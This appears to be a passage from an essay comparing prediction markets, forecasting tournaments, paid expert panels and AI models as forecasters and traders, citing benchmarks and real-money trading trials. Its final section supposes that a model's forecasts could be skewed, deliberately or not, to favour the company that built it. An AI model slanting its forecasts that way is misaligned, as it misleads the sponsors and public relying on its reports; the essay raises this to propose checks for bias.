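Forecasters in the tournament also explain their forecasts. One professional, Patrick Molgaard, expects AI to displace workers more slowly than its abilities would suggest. He cites photographic process workers, whose employment took five years to halve after 2010 even though digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete. Another, Ľuboš Saloky, expects total employment to fall by about 11% by 2035, because AI saves labour and mostly benefits the owners of capital. Unlike a market price of 62 cents, these explanations give a training agency something to examine, such as whether bookkeeping resembles photo processing.

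### Reputation and play money

Metaculus says its forecasters work for leaderboard places, medals, enjoyment and the satisfaction of contributing to a public resource, as well as for prizes. Recognizing forecasters with status takes little money. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in an IARPA forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% of forecasters the title "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference.

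Traders in play-money markets use points they can't cash out, often competing for a place on a leaderboard. This makes it easy to join and removes the risk of losing savings, but as with prizes, someone far behind may do best by taking wild bets. Points held in a long contract also can't be used for other trades, so a trader trying to climb the rankings has reason to prefer questions that settle soon.

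The political writer Richard Hanania doubts that prestige attracts the best forecasters. He suggests that the leaders on Metaculus may only be the best of the amateurs, while more talented people run hedge funds. He wants a platform like Metaculus that uses real money, run with a respected institution and probably heavily subsidised. His doubt is reasonable for financial questions, but it matters less for occupational employment, where hedge funds currently have little to trade and enthusiasts may be the only people making forecasts.

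### Paying experts for their time

A sponsor can pay a panel of selected people to forecast and explain their reasoning, as Karger and colleagues did for their survey at $100 an hour. The sponsor can ask about the occupations it cares about and ask follow-up questions of anyone with an unusual view. It knows the cost in advance and doesn't need to attract an audience.

The main weakness, as in that survey, is that people earn as much for a careless answer as for a careful one. A sponsor can hire people with good records, who have a reputation to protect, but those records mostly come from questions that settled within months. It could also pay for accuracy without scoring every answer. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if the sponsor checks each answer only with some probability. The sponsor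 could ask for forecasts on 50 occupations, draw one by lottery when the figures come out, and pay a bonus for accuracy on that one. Since forecasters don't know which occupation will be drawn, they have a reason to take some care with all 50.

### Paying before the answer is known

A bonus paid in 2036 still gives forecasters only a weak incentive to work hard in 2026. "Peer prediction" avoids the wait by basing payment on how forecasters' reports compare with each other, which also allows payment on questions that nobody will ever be able to check.

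The crudest version pays people when their answers match. Lehmann gives the example of two people labelling a photograph of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognises the species should still write "lynx", because the other person probably will. Similarly, an accountant who knows that several large firms are about to stop hiring graduates might earn more by repeating the official employment projection, which everyone has read.

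Reciprocal scoring is meant to reduce this problem by rewarding a group when its median forecast is close to another group's. Ezra Karger and three co-authors tested a version of it in 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Those paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were more accurate than those on flat pay. They were nearly as accurate as those paid for matching the outcome, and spent as long on the questions. But the people predicting superforecasters' answers had good reason to think the superforecasters knew more than they did, so the result may not hold for two equally knowledgeable groups.

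In an earlier experiment, players of a repeated peer-prediction game soon learned to agree on false answers that paid more, while people paid a flat amount were more honest. The game made coordination unusually easy and honest answers required no research, so this is probably close to the worst case for peer prediction.

In another design, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict what others will say. Most experiments on it told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the rule. Lehmann finds that this assurance improves honesty by itself, so these experiments provide little evidence about the rule itself. After reviewing more than 25 designs, Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using them, because the evidence is limited and most are too complicated for participants to understand.

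*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies the idea to a market. People forecast one at a time, after seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. A 5% chance, for example, would give an average of 20 forecasts. When the market closes, the last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the others are paid as if the last forecast were the outcome.

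Each contract pays out according to the last forecast, so nobody has to wait for official statistics. The trader who spent $511 on 847 contracts to move Hanson's market maker from 50 to 70 cents would gain about $167 if the last forecast is 80%, because each contract would pay 80 cents. If the last forecast is 60%, the trader would lose about $2.

The last forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth only if the person making it has seen plenty of other people's evidence. Suppose a trader's evidence supports a forecast of 49%, but the trader reports 99%. If the next person knows very little, takes the report as a sign of strong evidence and also says 99%, a trader scored against that person's forecast does better by lying than by being honest. The design therefore leaves a gap between each person it scores and the forecast it scores them against, so that enough new evidence can arrive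 to correct a lie.

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium needs strong assumptions. Everyone must start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly, care only about expected money and know that the others do too. Each person's evidence must also be independent of everyone else's, given the outcome. These assumptions fail badly for forecasts of AI and jobs, because experts disagree about how the economy would respond to the same AI systems, and many have read the same papers. Someone who expects accounting jobs to collapse, but thinks a conventional economist will forecast last, earns more by imitating the economist.

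Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the design on real people. It looks most useful for questions where ordinary payments don't work, such as the chance of a catastrophe that would make any later winnings worthless. For a contract on accountants in 2028, it would be safer to pay forecasters based on the actual outcome, which will be known soon enough.

### Comparing markets with combined forecasts

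The best-known comparison comes from the Good Judgment Project in the early 2010s. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or "prediction polls" and collected forecasts on 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Traders used an order book and competed on earnings. People in the polls stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores.

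Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. Suppose three people forecast 60%, 70% and 80%, and the third has the best record. The simple average is 70%. Doubling the third person's weight raises the average to 72.5%, and recalibration might raise it to 80%, because when people hold separate evidence for an event, their combined evidence can justify more confidence than any one person's.

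The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions, which is encouraging for forecasts of employment, although the long questions in that tournament lasted months rather than a decade. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the comparison left out the superforecasters, so the result didn't depend on them.

The study is weaker evidence about a well-funded market today. Its traders competed for rank rather than cash, so none had a financial reason to spend weeks on research. Its order book also had few traders, and the comparison with automated market makers in *Crowd Prediction Systems* suggests that such markets perform poorly. All the forecasters were people working without modern AI tools.

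That later study by Atanasov and co-authors (2024) also compared markets and team polls, among both ordinary and elite forecasters. Small groups chosen for their past accuracy beat larger crowds, while the difference between markets and polls was too small to distinguish from chance. A sponsor should therefore probably worry more about who forecasts than about whether they trade or answer polls.

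### What $40,000 buys

Suppose a sponsor has about $40,000 to spend on forecasts of AI's effect on jobs. The market subsidy is the $42,100 from the earlier example, which made $5,000 of research on one question worthwhile. Panelists earn an assumed $100 an hour, and the tournament resembles Metaculus's. All the figures exclude staff costs, and the tournament figures also exclude the professional forecasters' pay.

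| | Market subsidy | Tournament | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One question with a serious reward for research | About 90 questions with small rewards | Dozens of questions, from 50 experts working eight hours each |
| Speed of updating | Minutes, if traders are watching | Whenever forecasters return | Only when the sponsor pays for another round |
| Explanations | None required | Comments from some entrants | Written reasons from everyone |
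| Private knowledge | Rewards anyone who trades on it | Little reward, paid years later | Depends on whom the sponsor invites and what they may share |

The sponsor could spread the subsidy over 93 questions, but the expected reward for the same research on each question would drop from $5,000 to about $50. The panel's work could also be spread out, with ten experts working ten hours each quarter for a year to produce four rounds of forecasts for the same money. The subsidy's one financial advantage is that the sponsor gets some of it back if traders do little to improve the forecast, while prizes and wages are spent either way.

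For most occupational forecasts, the panel seems the best thing to pay for first. The research is mostly studying public statistics and what AI systems can do, and paying someone to do that is simpler than hoping a trader will. The panel could also identify questions that depend on private information, such as whether the largest accounting firms plan to halve their graduate intake next year. A few partners at those firms know the answer but probably wouldn't tell a panel. A subsidised contract would give them a reason to reveal it by trading, if the law and their employers' rules allowed it.

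## AI systems as traders and as a cheaper source of forecasts

A sponsor with no access to such partners could now have an AI system do the public part of the research very cheaply. For *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) had several models research and forecast 287 questions. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, took in about 970,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question. They also used that model to screen web pages, and paid about $1,200 for 3 billion tokens, or 40 cents per million. At that rate, researching a question costs roughly 40 cents, plus web searches.

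With Hanson's automated market maker, the subsidy needed to make research worthwhile is proportional to what the research costs:

| Research moves the estimate from 50% to | Maximum loss if research costs $5,000 | Maximum loss if research costs 40 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 55% or 45% | $692,000 | $55 |
| 70% or 30% | $42,100 | $3.37 |
| 90% or 10% | $9,400 | $0.75 |

The top row matters most for labour contracts, where research often shifts the odds only slightly. When research is cheap, an order book also needs less liquidity before someone will correct its price.

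In practice, a sponsor couldn't cut its subsidy to $3.37, because anyone could then move the price from 50 to 59 cents by spending a dollar. It would still have to pay for enough depth to make the price hard to move. Cheap research also doesn't reduce the cost of tying up money for years. And the table assumes that 40 cents of AI research is as informative as $5,000 of human research, which is far from certain.

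### How accurate the forecasts are

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, FABench, consists of yes-or-no questions on nine subjects. One example is whether UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%. Models had to forecast as if it were 1 July 2026, although the outcomes were known by the time of the test. The median forecast horizon was 62 days, and the longest was 184.

A test like this measures forecasting only if models can't look up the answers. FABench gives them an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before July, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. They can also search the live web, but another AI model first checks each page for later information, without seeing the question or its answer. It withheld 16% of the pages. A more careful check of 3,087 pages found only 14 that had passed the first check but revealed later events. FABench also blocks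 prediction-market sites so that models can't copy the price.

Leaks probably explain little of the result, since the archive alone, which can't contain later news, produced about four-fifths of the improvement from research. Here are the scores, converted to Brier scores:

| Model | No research | Archive and web | Pages read per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 | 8.9 |
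| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.220 | 0.192 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.232 | 0.6 |

Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, and answering 62%, the share of events that happened, would score 0.236. The best models clearly do better than both, but their forecasts are still far from perfect.

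For 54 of the questions, Wang and colleagues could compare the models with a Polymarket price from just before 1 July. Six of the eight models were close to the market, and the best three were slightly ahead of it. The largest lead was equivalent to about 0.02 in Brier score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that reliably detecting a lead of that size takes about 350 settled forecasts, so it is fair to conclude that the best models and the market were roughly level.

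Many of these markets were also thin. Among the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket, the median contract had only about $10,400 in total trading. Matching such a price is less impressive than matching that of a presidential election contract, but thin markets are the ones a sponsor would pay to improve.

The results may also depend on the date. In an earlier run on questions from March, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly worse with the archive than without it, though it was allowed far fewer searches and page reads.

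The available comparison with expert humans uses models from 2024, which are now several generations out of date. On ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121, according to figures that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite. The leading models scored 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI might overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026. That is plausible given the progress since, but FABench's results can't confirm it because the benchmark had no human panel.

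None of this is strong evidence that AI systems can forecast 2030 accurately. Researchers can fairly test a model only on events that happened after its training ended. Testing its five-year forecasts therefore takes about five years, by which time the model will probably have been replaced. A sponsor of prediction market contracts on labour outcomes who relies on AI forecasts has to assume that a model that forecasts well two months ahead will also do so several years ahead.

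### How an accurate forecaster loses money

A model that forecasts better than the market can still lose money by trading, partly because its own orders move the price. In the earlier order book for the developer contract, the displayed probability was 62%. If a model correctly puts the chance at 64% and buys 500 contracts, they are worth $320 on average but cost $321, because the order uses up the cheapest offers. If it had bought only the 200 contracts offered at 63 cents, its expected profit would have been $2.

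Bad choices of what to bet on can also lose money, even if trading costs nothing. Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are three companies competing to have the best AI model:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 10¢ | 89¢ | 1¢ |
| Forecast | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| True probability | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The forecast is bad, but it has a better expected Brier score than the market because it is much less wrong about company B. It differs most from the market on company A, by 51 points. A trader who bets only on company A pays 10 cents each for contracts worth 5 cents. A trader who bets on all three companies in proportion to the size of each difference buys 102 contracts on A and sells 100 on B and 2 on C. That trader loses about $5 on A, gains $79 on B and loses under $2 on C.

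The same applies across separate contracts. Suppose six contracts each cost 50 cents. A model correctly estimates a 70% probability for one, but estimates 52% for the other five, whose true probability is 45%. Its forecasts are more accurate than the market's on average, but if it buys 100 of each contract, it would make $20 on the first and lose a total of $25 on the other five, on average. If it buys 200 of the first and 20 of each of the others, it would make an average of $35 overall.

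Gu and colleagues prove that betting in proportion to disagreement makes money whenever the forecaster has the better expected Brier score, provided trading costs are low enough. They also prove that it is essentially the only strategy with this guarantee. For a yes-or-no contract with forecast p, price q and true probability t, the expected profit from buying 2(p − q) contracts is

[(q − t)² − (p − t)²] + (p − q)² − liquidity loss.

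The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage in accuracy. The second part depends only on how far the forecast is from the price, so a forecaster can profit while being less accurate than the market. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true probability is 60% and the forecast is 90%. The forecast is off by 30 percentage points and the price by only 10, but the forecaster still pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60.

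This matters when judging AI traders by their returns. Gu and colleagues tested the strategy on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models for events on Kalshi and Polymarket. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all beat the market by 0.003 to 0.008 on the study's accuracy measure. These three models had simulated returns of 27% to 39%, but most of this came from disagreeing with the market rather than from being more accurate. One version of GPT-5.5 returned 17% despite being slightly less accurate than the market on the same measure.

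Betting less on larger disagreements would have cut the three leading models' returns by 28 to 39 percentage points. The simulation assumed that trades never moved the price, so anyone trading large amounts would earn smaller returns.

### Models trading with real money

Gu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It finished with $360.67, a return of 80%, or 24% after they removed the three best and three worst trades. This shows that the strategy can make money after real spreads and fees on a very small scale, but a $200 account hardly tests the cost of moving the price.

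A larger trial, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), went badly. It gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, the models decided whether to trade. They could search the web and take notes, but could put at most 15% of their account into one market. From 9 February they also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose any market instead of being limited to a fixed list.

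| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Settled Kalshi bets won | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 31% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | −20.0% | 424 | 52% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 29% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15% | No trades |

Every model lost money on Kalshi. The early version of Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead on 6 February, but five days later it lost 9% within a few hours when several related bets settled against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result in the trial, gaining 6% on Polymarket over three days with simulated money. Simulated trades always went through, whereas the exchanges often rejected real orders because nobody was offering the other side.

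These losses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled Kalshi bets were on the weather, where Kalshi's prices have been more accurate than a leading public forecast. A model that looked up a public forecast and bet against the price would therefore lose money on average. The models also could only accept existing offers, so they paid the spread on nearly 3,000 trades. The six models may have lost less on Polymarket simply because they made fewer trades there, only 481.

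Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object to judging forecasters by profit, because profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. The table supports this objection. GLM-4.7 lost the least money although it won fewer than a third of its settled bets. The early Grok 4.20 won more than half of its bets but lost a fifth of its account.

Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports a similar failure in a test by the start-up General Reasoning, in which models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money betting through a simulated Premier League season. Newer models have since replaced those in Prediction Arena and may well trade better. But a sponsor that wants a forecast can ask a model for a probability and score the answer, so it doesn't need one that can trade.

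### Whether anyone still needs the market

Hall, in Free Systems, gives two reasons to keep prediction markets, even though paying thousands of dollars to improve a thin market looks wasteful if a model can match it for 40 cents.

Hall argues that market prices can help AI systems choose what to research from an endless supply of questions, by showing which ones are mispriced and so where more research would be worthwhile. Hall credits the idea to Alex Imas and Rohit Krishnan.

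Market prices are of limited use for choosing which questions an AI model should research. A model can't tell that a price of 30 cents is wrong until it has made its own forecast, and by then it has done the research. At 40 cents a question, a sponsor could also get a forecast for each of the 830 occupations in the official statistics for about $330, without needing a market to choose among them. Prices are more useful for deciding where to do expensive research, such as a survey of accounting firms. Even then, the subsidy rather than the price may direct attention, because it shows how much somebody is willing to pay for the answer.

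Hall's other reason is stronger. AI forecasters work mostly from public information, while a market can reward a business owner who sees demand falling before the drop appears in the data. More computing doesn't give a model access to what the partners of an accounting firm have decided in private. AI traders might even make gathering private information the main use of markets, because if they keep prices in line with public information, people can profit only from what they alone know. But market makers would then have more reason to fear that the people trading with them know more than they do, and would widen their spreads.

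AI forecasts may also partly depend on markets. The models on ForecastBench did better when given the crowd's forecast. Wang and colleagues cite a study of another system, AIA Forecaster, in which giving a model the market price closed about 42% of the performance gap between no web search and unrestricted search. If AI forecasts replaced markets, the AI systems would lose a useful source of information.

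Hall therefore wants both, and wants exchanges to offer AI traders open access, lower fees and payments for making markets. This seems sensible for questions that involve private knowledge. For an ordinary forecast, such as the number of accountants in 2028, asking several models is probably a better first step than subsidising a contract.

The public may choose between chatbots and prediction markets for reasons other than accuracy. The essay in Asterisk suggests picking an important topic, looking it up on Polymarket and asking Claude about it. Its writer, who sells AI forecasting, expects most people to prefer Claude's answer even if it is less accurate. A chatbot can explain the history, answer follow-up questions and discuss what to do, whereas a market gives only a number, and only for questions with precise rules. A student deciding whether to study accounting would find that conversation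 more useful than a market price.

Chatbots are convenient, but the essay notes that they are not yet trained to be accurate forecasters, and a fluent explanation can make a poor forecast persuasive. Their casual answers also leave no public record that anyone can check for calibration. A sponsor could fix this by publishing forecasts from several models on a fixed date and scoring them when the official figures come out.

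### When traders rely on the same models

A market averages out individual mistakes only if people make different ones. Suppose traders holding 80% of the money all use a model that says 70%, the rest believe 50%, and 50% is correct. Under the weighted average described earlier, the price is

0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 50% = 66%.

The market may have thousands of accounts, high volume and a tight spread, but its price mostly reflects one model's opinion. An outsider who knows that the correct probability is 50 percent could sell at 66 cents and expect to make 16 cents per contract. Whether such trades correct the price depends on how much money the outsider has and how many others also trust their own research over the model's.

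In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) measured how closely models' errors match by giving six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without web access. For events that happened before the end of 2024, which the Claude models could have learned about in training, the average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42. For events after June 2025, it was 0.62, with most of the increase among the Claude models.

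That figure overstates the problem, because forecasters' squared errors can match even when nobody has made a mistake. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both get the same large squared error. The models in the study also came from only two companies.

FABench gives clearer evidence, since its models came from six companies. On 28 of the 287 questions, all eight models did worse than a forecast of 50%, even after research. One question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. The models put the chance between 72% and 99%, because published industry forecasts were well above $56.6 million. The film took $43.1 million. Using eight models instead of one did not prevent the error, because they all relied on the same bad forecasts.

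The same could easily happen with jobs. If most published articles predict that AI will soon replace accountants, models that draw on them will tend to make the same prediction, and so will traders who consult those models. A sponsor can check for this by comparing the models' explanations as well as their probabilities, because eight forecasts that all rest on one consultancy's report provide little more information than one.

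### Models that forecast their makers' fortunes

Many contracts on AI concern the companies that build the forecasting models. FABench asked whether Kimi K3 would be released by the end of July, and Kimi K3 was one of the models that answered. Prediction Arena's Kalshi markets included one on which company had the top AI model, and the traders were models from five of the competing companies.

A model's forecasts could favour its maker without anyone intending it. Its training data may include many of the company's announcements, or the company may have trained it to describe its products warmly. A company could also bias the forecasts deliberately, to help a product launch or a sale of shares. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer some FABench questions, mostly political ones, so a company's rules can also determine which forecasts its model will give.

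These are risks rather than documented cases of bias. A sponsor could check for bias by asking models from several companies the same question, with and without company names in it. If Claude gave Anthropic a 60% chance of leading a benchmark while other companies' models gave it 45%, the sponsor could leave Claude out of the average. But the sponsor would need many such questions to tell bias from ordinary disagreement, since Claude might be right.

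Excluding one model doesn't work for questions about jobs, because every AI company has an interest in the answer. The direction of any bias is also hard to guess. A company wants customers to believe its software can do an accountant's work, but it may not want voters to believe accountants will lose their jobs. For these questions, a sponsor would do well to keep paying a few people to forecast independently before they see the models' forecasts.
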